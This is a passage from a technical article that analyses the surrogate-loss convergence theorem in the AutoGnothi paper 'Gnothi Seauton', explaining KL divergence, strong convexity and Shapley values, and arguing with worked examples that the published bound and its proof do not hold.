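# Divergence bounds between a black-box model and a gradient-trained surrogate, and whether they make explanations faithful

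## What are a surrogate, a divergence and a faithful explanation?

In machine learning, a surrogate is a model trained to imitate another model. One of its main uses is explanation. When a neural network is too complex to interpret directly, people who want to know which parts of an input drove a particular output can train a surrogate to reproduce the network's outputs, then compute the explanation from the surrogate. How well that explanation describes the original network depends on how closely the two models are related. A divergence bound is a mathematical upper limit on the average difference between their outputs.

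*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) contains a bound of this kind. The paper introduces AutoGnothi, a method for explaining image and text classifiers, and offers "theoretically guaranteed self-interpretability". Its full title also includes "faithful". Whether the bound justifies that word depends on how we define it, and on a few definitions from optimisation and game theory.

### Why explain a stand-in?

A feature is one piece of an input, such as a patient's age, a word or a square patch of an image. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues 26 explanation methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it and recording how the output changes. But an ordinary network needs every feature to produce an output, so it is "undefined on partial input" (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*). A common workaround fills the gap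 with values from other data points. With handwritten digits, this puts pixels from one digit into an image of another. The result resembles nothing in the training data, so the network's output on it may mean very little.

A surrogate trained on inputs with missing pieces avoids the problem. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) compared several ways of removing random patches from images, using classifiers that divide each image into 196 patches. When fewer than a quarter of the patches were removed, most methods gave predictions close to those for the full image. When more were removed, predictions from networks without extra training moved further from the full-image predictions, while those from networks trained on masked images stayed much closer. Their explanation method, ViT Shapley, uses a surrogate because it also needs outputs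 for heavily masked images.

Saving computation is another motive. Calculating exactly how much each patch mattered can require the model's output on every subset of patches, and 196 patches have about 10^59 subsets. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Sampling helps, but Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed more than 100,000 samples to converge on their image models, so they trained another network to produce the scores in a single pass. AutoGnothi reduces the computation needed for training. On ImageNette, a ten-class image dataset, its surrogates have 97 percent fewer trainable parameters than ViT Shapley's.

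Another reason to use a surrogate is lack of access to the original model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that most people reach the leading language models through interfaces that return, at best, log-probabilities for a few likely words. Anyone who wants to study internals has to use a different, open model and hope that the findings carry over. But the surrogates in that paper are trained independently, so a theorem about training a surrogate to imitate the original does not apply to them. Lack of access also doesn't explain the design of AutoGnothi, whose surrogate is a small side branch that takes in the original network's intermediate activations, so its user needs access to the whole network. In this setting, "black box" means that a model is hard to understand, and only sometimes that it is hard to access.

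### Original model, surrogate, explainer

Both ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi involve three networks, and confusion between the last two is easy.

| | Takes in | Returns | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model $f$ | the full input $x$ | class probabilities | the task's own labels |
| Surrogate $g$ | the masked input $x_s$ | class probabilities | the output $f(x)$ |
| Explainer $\phi$ | the full input $x$ and a class | one score per feature | outputs of $g$ under many masks |

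A mask $s$ is a string of zeros and ones with one digit per feature, where 1 means that the feature stays visible. The masked input $x_s$ contains only the visible features. The surrogate is trained first, against the original model, and the explainer is then trained against the surrogate. The original model does not change during training.

Vidal and Ferry use "surrogate" differently, to mean a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules, that a person can read directly in place of the complicated one. The surrogates in ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi are neural networks that nobody can read. They estimate what the original model would have predicted from only some pieces of the input.

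### Kullback-Leibler divergence

To train an imitator one needs a measure of how badly it imitates. Here the measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same classes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose the original model gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the surrogate gives (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or $0.529-0.161=0.368$ nats. Swapping the two distributions changes it to 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also grows without bound as $q$ gives a probability closer and closer to zero to a class to which $p$ gives positive probability.

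The surrogate loss averages this quantity over inputs and masks:

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g_\beta(x_s)\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\beta$ stands for all the surrogate's adjustable numbers, or parameters. Covert and colleagues draw each mask by choosing how many features to show, from none to all with equal probability, and then choosing that many at random. Because $f$ receives the whole input and $g$ only the visible part, the lowest loss that any surrogate can reach, called the loss floor, is often above zero. The excess loss is the current loss minus its minimum.

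### Gradient descent and strong convexity

Gradient descent is the basic procedure for lowering a loss. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\beta)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the parameters the opposite way:

$$\beta_{k+1}=\beta_k-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\beta_k).$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the parameters, the iteration count $t$ is the number of updates, and the initialisation $\beta_0$ is where the parameters start.

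A loss with a single parameter, $\mathcal{L}(\beta)=\tfrac12\beta^2$, shows the effects of the initialisation, the step size and the number of updates. Its gradient is $\beta$, so every update multiplies $\beta$ by $1-\alpha$, and after $t$ updates $\beta_t=(1-\alpha)^t\beta_0$. Starting from 10 with a step size of 0.1, the parameter is at 3.49 after ten updates and at 0.05 after fifty. Starting from 1 would put it ten times closer to the minimum after the same number of updates. With a step size of 2.5, each update overshoots the minimum and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. The initialisation matters more on a loss surface with several valleys, because it can determine which valley the procedure ends up in.

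The one-parameter example behaves well because its loss is strongly convex. Picture a bowl. Choose any point on its inner surface, and slide a parabola of fixed curvature $\mu$ up from below until it touches the bowl at that point with the same slope. If the parabola never pokes through the bowl anywhere, whichever point you chose, the bowl is strongly convex with constant $\mu$. In symbols, for all $\beta$ and $\beta'$,

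$$\mathcal{L}(\beta')\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}(\beta)+\nabla\mathcal{L}(\beta)\cdot(\beta'-\beta)+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\beta'-\beta\|^2,\qquad \mu>0.$$

A loss with a flat valley floor is not strongly convex, because it does not curve upward along the floor. A loss with several separate valleys is not strongly convex either, because it curves downward between them. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, and parameters with an excess loss near zero must lie near it. If the loss is smooth enough, strong convexity means that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has no eigenvalue below a positive constant $\mu$ at any setting of the parameters. The AutoGnothi bound, which combines step size, number of updates and starting loss, sets $\mu$ to the smallest eigenvalue of the surrogate loss's Hessian.

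### The Shapley value

The scores that the explainer estimates come from cooperative game theory. Suppose $d$ players can form teams, and a function $v(s)$ gives the earnings of the team $s$. The Shapley value divides the earnings of the full team among its members, and gives each player the average of what that player adds on joining, over all orders in which the team could assemble. Covert and colleagues write it as

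$$\phi_i(v)=\frac1d\sum_{s:\,s_i=0}\binom{d-1}{\mathbf 1^\top s}^{-1}\big(v(s+e_i)-v(s)\big).$$

The sum runs over the teams without player $i$. The term $\mathbf 1^\top s$ is the number of players in the team, and $s+e_i$ is that team after $i$ joins. The inverse binomial coefficient gives every team size the same total weight. With three players, joining the empty team has weight 1/3, joining each of the two one-player teams has weight 1/6, and joining the two-player team has weight 1/3. These weights add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average.

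The formula in *Gnothi Seauton* omits the inverse. As printed, its weights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 2, so a player who adds exactly one unit to every team would receive a value of two. This looks like a misprint. The loss that trains AutoGnothi's explainer does not use the formula.

Shapley values have properties that people tend to want from a fair division. The credits add up to the whole team's gain over the empty team, players with equal contributions get equal credit, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and let $v(s)=g_y(x_s)$, the surrogate's probability for class $y$ when only the features in $s$ are visible. Vidal and Ferry stress that the scores depend a good deal on the choice of $v$. This $v$ does not include the original model $f$, so even a perfect calculation yields the Shapley values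 of the surrogate, which are connected to $f$ only through the surrogate's training.

### Three things called "faithful"

Output agreement is how close the two models' predictions are over a stated distribution of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "fidelity" for one version of it, which is how accurately an explanation that is itself a model can mimic the original's decisions. Vidal and Ferry reserve "faithful surrogate" for the strictest version, in which the two models agree on every input in the domain of interest, and call a surrogate "empirical" if it has to match only on a finite sample. An average KL divergence is looser than the strict version, because the average can be low even when the models differ greatly on rare inputs. It also measures only how closely the surrogate matches the original model, which may itself be wrong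 about the world. In experiments by Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, some surrogates that closely matched a network predicted the actual data worse than plain linear models did.

Feature scores have attribution faithfulness if they reflect how the original model's output responds when someone changes or removes features. A clinician needs this property to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three published measures of it can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They regard faithfulness as a shared but incompletely specified requirement, and note that the literature also uses "fidelity" as a synonym for it. A claim of attribution faithfulness therefore means little unless the test is specified.

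Mechanistic faithfulness is a stricter standard still. An explanation meets it when it describes how the original model actually computes its output. Olah (2025), in an informal note titled *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list but use different steps. Olah worries that transcoders, simplified replacements for parts of a network that researchers use to trace its computation, can reproduce a part's outputs through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical model whose true computation was known, the replacement turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts and still matched the model's behaviour.

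Chlenski and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions when they measure prediction, attribution and mechanistic fidelity separately. A premise that Jacovi and Goldberg found beneath much earlier work would link them. They named it the Model Assumption, and it holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If "process" means the steps of a computation, sorting algorithms are a counterexample, since two of them can produce the same output through different steps. The counterexample doesn't settle what output agreement implies for feature scores, which describe responses to changed inputs, not internal steps.

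The central question is whether a bound on output agreement, such as the one in *Gnothi Seauton*, also implies attribution faithfulness or mechanistic faithfulness, and under what extra conditions.

### A running example

An example small enough to work through by hand has two binary input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two classes. Each feature is 1 with probability one half, and the two are independent unless a variant of the example makes them dependent. The original model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 when $x_1=1$ and 0.1 when $x_1=0$, and its output does not depend on $x_2$.

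The four possible masks show both features, only the first, only the second, or neither. Under the sampling rule above, the masks showing both and neither each have probability 1/3, and the two single-feature masks each have probability 1/6. A surrogate must return a probability for every pattern that can appear: four with both features visible, two with only $x_1$, two with only $x_2$, and one with neither. The surrogate is therefore a table of nine numbers, and an explainer for it returns two scores for each input and class.

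## What does the published bound say, and does its proof hold?

Shaobo Wang and seven co-authors presented AutoGnothi, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additions to it, at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. This saves memory, but they also argue in *Gnothi Seauton* that retraining the whole network to explain itself may change its predictions, and then nobody can be sure that the explanation still concerns the same model.

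### How AutoGnothi builds its surrogate

The original model is a transformer, a network that splits its input into tokens (here image patches or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of blocks. Inside each block, the tokens exchange information through attention. AutoGnothi freezes this network and attaches a side network with the same number of blocks but a much smaller width. With a reduction factor of 8, the side network represents each token with 96 numbers instead of 768. Each side block takes in the output of the matching original block through a small connecting layer, and a final layer turns the last side block's output into class probabilities. For ViT-base, an image classifier with 85.8 million parameters, the side network has 2.2 million.

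To hide a patch, AutoGnothi stops the other tokens from attending to it. The masked input then runs through the frozen network and the side network together. Training adjusts only the side network's weights, which are the $\beta$ of the surrogate loss, so it needs no backpropagation through the frozen network, and this accounts for most of the memory saving.

AutoGnothi has three training stages. The side network starts from random weights and first learns the classification task for 25 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It then trains for 50 epochs as a surrogate, on masked inputs. Finally, AutoGnothi copies the surrogate's weights into the explainer, replaces the output layer with one that returns feature scores, and trains the explainer for 100 epochs. The finished system returns both the original model's prediction and the explainer's scores. The theorem's starting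 point $\beta_0$ is not a random network, because the side network can already classify when surrogate training begins.

### Theorem 1 and the argument for it

The theorem in *Gnothi Seauton* covers the surrogate stage. Suppose that gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ runs for $t$ iterations from $\beta_0$. Theorem 1 is then the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,g_\beta(x_s))\big]\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\mu}(1-\mu\alpha)^t\big(\mathcal{L}(\beta_0)-\mathcal{L}^\star\big),$$

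where $\mathcal{L}^\star$ is the optimal loss and $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the surrogate loss's Hessian. The proof, in an appendix, takes less than a page:

1. For a single input $x$, the loss is convex in $\beta$, because KL divergence is convex in the surrogate's output $g_\beta(x_s)$ and that output is a smooth function of $\beta$.
2. The smallest eigenvalue $\mu$ of the Hessian is positive, because KL divergence is strictly convex. The loss is therefore $\mu$-strongly convex.
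3. By the standard result for gradient descent on strongly convex functions, $\mathcal{L}(\beta_t)-\mathcal{L}^\star\le(1-\mu\alpha)^t(\mathcal{L}(\beta_0)-\mathcal{L}^\star)$.
4. The expected KL divergence is at most $\mathcal{L}(\beta_t)$.
5. Substituting the bound from line 3 into line 4 gives the theorem.

Line 4 is an equality, because the surrogate loss is defined as the expected KL divergence. The move from a single input in lines 1 and 2 to an average over all inputs in line 3 is also harmless, because an average of functions that are strongly convex with the same constant is strongly convex with that constant. The problems are in the convexity argument and the final substitution.

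### Convex in the outputs, but not in the weights

A convex function of a smooth function need not be convex. For example, $(u-1)^2$ is convex in $u$, but if $u=ab$, the product of two weights, then $(ab-1)^2$ is not convex in the weights. It equals 0 at $a=b=1$ and at $a=b=-1$, but 1 at the midpoint $a=b=0$, and a convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both endpoints. Neural networks multiply weights together in the same way, because the output of one layer is the input of the next.

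The loss of a real network can't be strongly convex in $\beta$, because a strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser and the network's loss never has just one. A hidden unit is one of the numbers that a layer computes and passes on. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes $\beta$ but not the function the network computes. So if the original $\beta$ minimises the loss, the swapped one does too. If the two units are identical, the swap leaves $\beta$ unchanged, but shifting some outgoing weight from one unit to the other gives new minimisers without affecting the output.

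The last layer of a classifier raises a simpler obstacle. The network computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $q_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so raising all the biases in the last layer by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The loss surface is therefore flat in that direction at every point, and the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian is never above zero. If $\mu$ is zero, the factor $1/2\mu$ is undefined. If $\mu$ is negative, the right-hand side of Theorem 1 is negative or zero, so it cannot be an upper bound on a positive KL divergence.

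Line 2 has a separate error. Strict convexity means that between any two points on its graph, a function lies below the straight line joining them. This is a weaker condition than having curvature of at least some positive $\mu$. For example, $x^4$ is strictly convex, but its second derivative, $12x^2$, is zero at the minimum. Gradient descent slows down near that point, and once the loss is small, ten times as many updates lower it by a factor of only about a hundred. Under the rate in line 3, if the first hundred updates cut the excess loss to a tenth of its initial value, a thousand would cut it to a ten-billionth.

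In the running example, the surrogate is a table of nine probabilities, and whether its loss is strongly convex depends on which parameters we use to describe the table. If the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the loss is strongly convex, because the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian never drops below about 0.24, whatever the table contains. If the table instead stores a logit for class 1 in each cell, we can fix the other class's logit at zero and compute the probability $q$ from the two, as a network would. Fixing that logit removes the flat direction, but the curvature along each remaining logit is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which shrinks towards zero as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, so no positive $\mu$ works for every setting of the table.

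### The minimum that drops out

Assuming strong convexity would not be enough to prove the theorem, because the substitution in line 5 would still fail. Line 3 bounds the excess loss, $\mathcal{L}(\beta_t)-\mathcal{L}^\star$, but the expected KL divergence is the whole loss, $\mathcal{L}(\beta_t)$. Combining the two must leave an $\mathcal{L}^\star$ on the right-hand side, which the printed bound omits.

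This matters because the optimal loss can be above zero. The right-hand side of Theorem 1 shrinks towards zero as training continues, so the theorem implies that a surrogate that receives only part of an input will eventually match the original model's output on the full input. That is impossible in the running example, where the original model's output depends entirely on $x_1$. When the mask hides $x_1$, the surrogate's input doesn't determine whether the output should be 0.9 or 0.1, so no table brings the loss below 0.184 nats.

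If the table starts at its best setting, the initial loss equals the optimal loss, so the bracket in Theorem 1 is zero and the printed bound is zero for every $t$. But the actual loss is 0.184. This loss is a KL divergence and is strongly convex in the nine probabilities, so the example refutes the theorem even if we grant the convexity assumption.

A quadratic loss shows how the gap changes during training. Let $\mathcal{L}(\beta)=0.184+\tfrac12(\beta-\beta^\star)^2$, so that $\mu=1$, and let the loss start 0.5 above its minimum. With a step size of 0.5, each update halves the distance to $\beta^\star$, which divides the excess loss by four.

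| Updates | Actual loss | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6840 | 0.2500 | 0.6840 |
| 1 | 0.3090 | 0.1250 | 0.4340 |
| 2 | 0.2153 | 0.0625 | 0.3090 |
| 5 | 0.1845 | 0.0078 | 0.1996 |
| 10 | 0.1840 | 0.0002 | 0.1845 |

After five updates the loss is more than twenty times the printed bound. The bound is already wrong before training starts.

The last column comes from the statement that lines 1 to 4 would support if the loss were strongly convex. Its derivation is short. Let $M$ be the largest curvature of the loss, meaning that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds $M$ anywhere. If the step size is at most $1/M$, each update lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient:

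$$\mathcal{L}(\beta_{k+1})\ \le\ \mathcal{L}(\beta_k)-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\beta_k)\|^2.$$

Strong convexity then guarantees that the gradient is large whenever the loss is far from its minimum. To see this, take the inequality that defines strong convexity and choose $\beta'$ to make each side as small as possible. The left side becomes $\mathcal{L}^\star$ and the right side becomes $\mathcal{L}(\beta)-\tfrac{1}{2\mu}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\beta)\|^2$. Rearranging gives

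$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\beta)\|^2\ \ge\ 2\mu\big(\mathcal{L}(\beta)-\mathcal{L}^\star\big).$$

Together, the two inequalities show that each update multiplies the excess loss by at most $1-\mu\alpha$. After $t$ updates, and with the minimum back in its place,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,g_{\beta_t}(x_s))\big]\ \le\ \mathcal{L}^\star+(1-\mu\alpha)^t\big(\mathcal{L}(\beta_0)-\mathcal{L}^\star\big),\qquad 0<\alpha\le\tfrac1M.$$

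This theorem is correct for strongly convex losses, but it is much weaker than the published one because more training can remove only the second term. If $\mathcal{L}^\star$ is large, the surrogate will stay far from the original model on average, however long it is trained.

### The factor 1/2μ and the step size

The corrected statement has no factor of $1/2\mu$. The factor appears in line 5 without comment, though nothing in line 3 or line 4 produces it. It may be left over from the gradient inequality above, which we can also write as $\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^\star\le\tfrac{1}{2\mu}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$. This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) explain in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* that it is enough for a geometric rate even without convexity. Replacing the squared gradient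 norm in the condition with the initial excess loss would give a result much like Theorem 1, but this is only a guess about where the factor came from.

The factor $1/2\mu$ cannot be right, because it makes the bound depend on the units in which we record the weights. Suppose we divide every number in $\beta$ by ten and have the network multiply it by ten again before use. The curvature $\mu$ becomes a hundred times larger. If we also make the step size $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller, training produces the same sequence of surrogates, with the same KL divergences. The product $\mu\alpha$ has not changed, so neither has $(1-\mu\alpha)^t$. But $1/2\mu$ is now a hundred times smaller, and so is the published bound. By repeating this rescaling, we could make the bound as small as we liked without improving the surrogate.

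The theorem is still false if we restore the missing $\mathcal{L}^\star$ but keep the factor. In the quadratic example with zero updates, the bound would require the initial excess loss to be at most half of itself, which is impossible when that excess is positive.

The theorem also omits the upper limit on step size that gradient descent needs. For the one-parameter loss $\tfrac12\beta^2$ with a step size of 2.5, each update overshoots further, and $1-\mu\alpha=-1.5$, so the printed bound is negative after one update. Keeping $\mu\alpha$ below 1 is not enough, because $\mu$ measures the smallest curvature of the loss, and the largest curvature determines how big a step is safe. For example, $\tfrac12\beta_1^2+50\beta_2^2$ has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in the other, and its loss at $\beta_1=0$, $\beta_2=0.1$ is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the rate in line 3 would halve the loss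 at every update, but the first update from that point sends $\beta_2$ to $-4.9$ and the loss to about 1,200. The condition $\alpha\le1/M$ rules this out. Leaving it out is a routine omission and by far the easiest of the faults to repair.

### Where the argument came from

According to the appendix of *Gnothi Seauton*, the proofs of its theorems follow two earlier papers with similar results for a single data point. Both papers use strong convexity, which holds in both cases because they apply it to something other than a network's weights.

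The older of the two appears in the AutoGnothi references under its authors' first names, as Simon and Vincent. In it, Grah and Thouvenot (2020), in *A Projected Stochastic Gradient Algorithm for Estimating Shapley Value*, estimate the Shapley values of one prediction at a time. They start from a known result, that the Shapley values are the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. With $v(\emptyset)=0$, the task is to choose scores $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ that minimise

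$$F(\phi)=\sum_{S} w_S\Big(v(S)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big)^2$$

while adding up to the full team's earnings. The sum runs over every team $S$ except the empty one and the full one, and the weights $w_S$ depend only on team size. The method draws a team at random, moves the scores a little to fit that team's earnings better, and then projects them back onto the set of scores with the right total. Grah and Thouvenot prove how fast the error shrinks under different choices of step size.

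Here the values $v(S)$ are fixed and the only unknowns are the $d$ scores. $F$ is quadratic in them, so its Hessian is the same everywhere, and one calculation shows whether it is strongly convex. In the running example, suppose both features of the input equal 1 and the surrogate gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 when $x_1$ is included and 0.5 when it is not. Relative to the empty team, $x_1$ alone adds 0.4 and $x_2$ alone adds 0. Both single-feature teams have weight ½, so $F=\tfrac12(0.4-\phi_1)^2+\tfrac12\phi_2^2$. This function has curvature 1 in every direction, so it is strongly convex, and its minimum is at the correct Shapley values, 0.4 and 0.

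The other source is the ViT Shapley paper, where Covert and colleagues apply the same quadratic to their explainer. For a single input and class, they prove that the explainer's loss is strongly convex in the scores it outputs, with constant $\mu=1/H_{d-1}$, where $H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{d-1}$. This constant is 1 for two features, matching the bowl above, and about 0.17 for 196 image patches. They use this convexity to bound the explainer's distance from the surrogate's exact Shapley values in terms of its excess loss.

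Their result applies to an explainer with any weights, however they were obtained, and doesn't include an iteration count or step size. They state that the error goes to zero if training brings the loss to its optimum, but they don't try to prove that it will. For the surrogate, they derive what the optimal one would return but give no convergence theorem.

The proof of Theorem 1 fails where it transfers strong convexity from the scores to the weights. The same confusion appears in AutoGnothi's version of the explainer proof, which writes the Hessian as a derivative with respect to the explainer's weights $\theta$ where the original uses the scores $\phi$. The slip is harmless there because the algebra still concerns the scores, but the surrogate proof has no quadratic to rely on.

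### From plain gradient descent to the actual training run

Even a valid theorem about gradient descent would describe a different procedure from the one used to train AutoGnothi's networks. *Gnothi Seauton* reports training the classifier using AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 32 images. For the surrogate, it reports training for 50 epochs and gives the rule for choosing the final model, but does not repeat the optimiser, learning rate or batch size. These were probably similar, since Covert and colleagues used the same learning rate for the classifier and the surrogate, and AutoGnothi's explainer stage also uses AdamW at $10^{-5}$.

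AdamW adjusts each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradients, and it also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The factor $1-\mu\alpha$ comes from the plain update rule and does not carry over to AdamW. Training in batches adds noise, because each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient. The final surrogate is the version with the lowest validation loss (the loss on images kept out of training), which may not be the version after the last update.

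The loss in Theorem 1 is an average over the whole distribution of inputs, while the optimiser works on a finite training set, which for ImageNette has 9,469 images. Whatever the convergence rate on the training set, the surrogate could still match the original model closely on those images and less well on new ones.

Still, it is worth asking what the rate would require if we took it at face value. With 9,469 images in batches of 32, an epoch has 296 updates, and 50 epochs have 14,800. To cut the excess loss a hundredfold we need $(1-\mu\alpha)^t=0.01$. For small $\mu\alpha$ this means

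$$\mu\approx\frac{\ln 100}{\alpha t}=\frac{4.605}{10^{-5}\times14{,}800}\approx31.$$

The loss would need an upward curvature of at least 31 in every direction, at every setting of the 2.2 million weights, including the direction in which the softmax makes it flat. With $\mu=1$, the formula would guarantee a reduction of only 14 percent for the same run, and a hundredfold reduction would take about 1,560 epochs. These numbers illustrate how demanding the formula is, but they are not evidence that AutoGnothi's training failed, since AdamW takes steps of a quite different size from plain gradient descent at the same learning rate.

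AutoGnothi computes the validation loss to choose its final model, and this loss directly estimates the left-hand side of Theorem 1, so there is no need to infer a finished surrogate's loss from a convergence rate. A theorem could add a reason to expect a low loss before training starts, or show how the loss depends on the size of the side network.

### Can a side network match a fully trained one?

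*Gnothi Seauton* presents Theorem 1 as a guarantee that training only the side network can work about as well as training a full surrogate, such as the one in ViT Shapley, in which every weight is trained. A proof of this would be useful because the case for AutoGnothi is that it gets similar results with a small fraction of the trainable parameters.

Even the corrected inequality does not compare different architectures. It relates a network's loss after $t$ updates to the lowest loss that the same network can reach, which is $\mathcal{L}^\star_{\text{side}}$ for the side network and $\mathcal{L}^\star_{\text{full}}$ for the fully trained one. Convergence would bring each network close to its own minimum, but the conclusion also needs a bound on the difference $\mathcal{L}^\star_{\text{side}}-\mathcal{L}^\star_{\text{full}}$, which the proof does not provide. The proof doesn't involve the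 reduction factor, so if it worked for a side network with 96 numbers per token, it would work equally well for one with a single number per token. The paper's experiments suggest that size does matter, since the quality of the explanations fell when the side network was made very narrow, which the paper attributes to a lack of capacity.

The claim of comparable performance may well be true. It is reasonable to expect a small side network to do well, because it can draw on everything that the frozen transformer computes. *Gnothi Seauton* also supports the claim with accuracy measurements on masked inputs, but Theorem 1 adds no further support.

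The paper's larger claim, "theoretically guaranteed self-interpretability", rests on Theorem 1 and a second theorem, which bounds the explainer's error relative to the Shapley values it estimates. If the explainer's targets come from the surrogate, the guarantee needs a sound link from the surrogate back to the original model, which Theorem 1 was supposed to provide.

Later work has criticised that link in surrogate methods generally, without referring to this proof. In *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, Fan, Yang and Ma (2025) object that the explainers in ViT Shapley and in FastSHAP, the earlier method on which it builds, ultimately interpret the surrogate and not the model that people want explained. The objection also applies to AutoGnothi, which trains its explainer in the same way. Fan, Yang and Ma avoid a surrogate by fine-tuning the classifier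 itself on whole and masked images at once. They build each class score as a sum of contributions from the patches, which training pushes towards the Shapley values. However, fine-tuning changes the classifier, which AutoGnothi avoids by freezing the backbone, so the explanations describe the fine-tuned model and not the original. The two models disagree on some images, since on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, the fine-tuned version of ViT-base classifies 76.8 percent of images correctly and the ordinary version 75.0 percent.

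## What does the surrogate converge to when inputs are hidden?

Hiding features makes inputs that differ only in those features look the same, so the surrogate must return a single answer for all of them, even if the original model's outputs for them are far apart. The surrogate's training loss determines which answer is best.

### The best answer is an average

In the running example, suppose that only $x_2$ is visible and that it equals 1. The full input could be (0, 1), to which the original model gives a class 1 probability of 0.1, or (1, 1), to which it gives 0.9. Both are equally likely, and the answer with the lowest expected KL divergence is their mean, 0.5. In general, the best surrogate returns the original model's average output over all inputs that agree with the visible part:

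$$m(x_s)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_s=x_s\big].$$

$m(x_s)$ is the conditional average of $f$ over all inputs that match the visible features, weighted by how often each input occurs in the data. When the mask hides nothing, only $x$ itself matches, so $m(x_s) = f(x)$.

Covert and colleagues give this property as their reason for training ViT Shapley's surrogate with KL divergence. They had already derived the same optimum for squared error and cross-entropy in *Explaining by Removing*. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* proves the result for every Bregman loss, a family that includes squared error and KL divergence. But if the KL divergence compared $g$ to $f$ instead of $f$ to $g$, the optimum would be a rescaled geometric mean. For two equally likely outputs of 0.9 and 0.5, that gives 0.75, while the ordinary mean is 0.7.

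This result holds only if the choice of mask does not depend on the input. ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi meet this condition because they draw masks at random. Covert and colleagues point out that L2X, an earlier method, does not, because a network chooses which features to show for each input. A mask chosen that way can reveal the values it hides. If a rule in the running example hid $x_1$ only when it equalled 1, then a missing $x_1$ would have to be 1, and the best answer would be 0.9.

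### Splitting the loss in two

We can now separate the part of the surrogate loss that training can remove from the part that it can't. Fix a mask and a masked input, and put the conditional average into the logarithm:

$$\ln\frac{f_k}{g_k}=\ln\frac{f_k}{m_k}+\ln\frac{m_k}{g_k}.$$

Multiply by $f_k$, add up over the classes, and average over all the full inputs that fit the visible part. The ratio $m_k/g_k$ is the same for all of those inputs, so the averaging only affects the $f_k$ in front of its logarithm, which becomes $m_k$. Averaging over masked inputs and masks then gives

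$$\mathcal{L}(\beta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,m(x_s))\big]}_{\text{loss floor}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m(x_s)\,\|\,g_\beta(x_s))\big]}_{\text{distance from the average}}.$$

The loss floor does not contain $g$, so training can't change it. The distance from the average is zero if the surrogate returns $m(x_s)$ for every masked input that can occur, and positive otherwise. An appendix to the ViT Shapley paper splits the loss the same way for a single masked input, with the floor written only as "const." AutoGnothi took its surrogate loss from that paper, which already contained the reason AutoGnothi's printed bound can't hold.

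The floor for the running example is easy to work out by hand. The table uses an input with $x_1=1$, and an input with $x_1=0$ gives the same divergences.

| Visible features | Probability of mask | Best output for class 1 | KL from $f(x)$ | Contribution to floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1/6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.061 |
| neither | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.123 |

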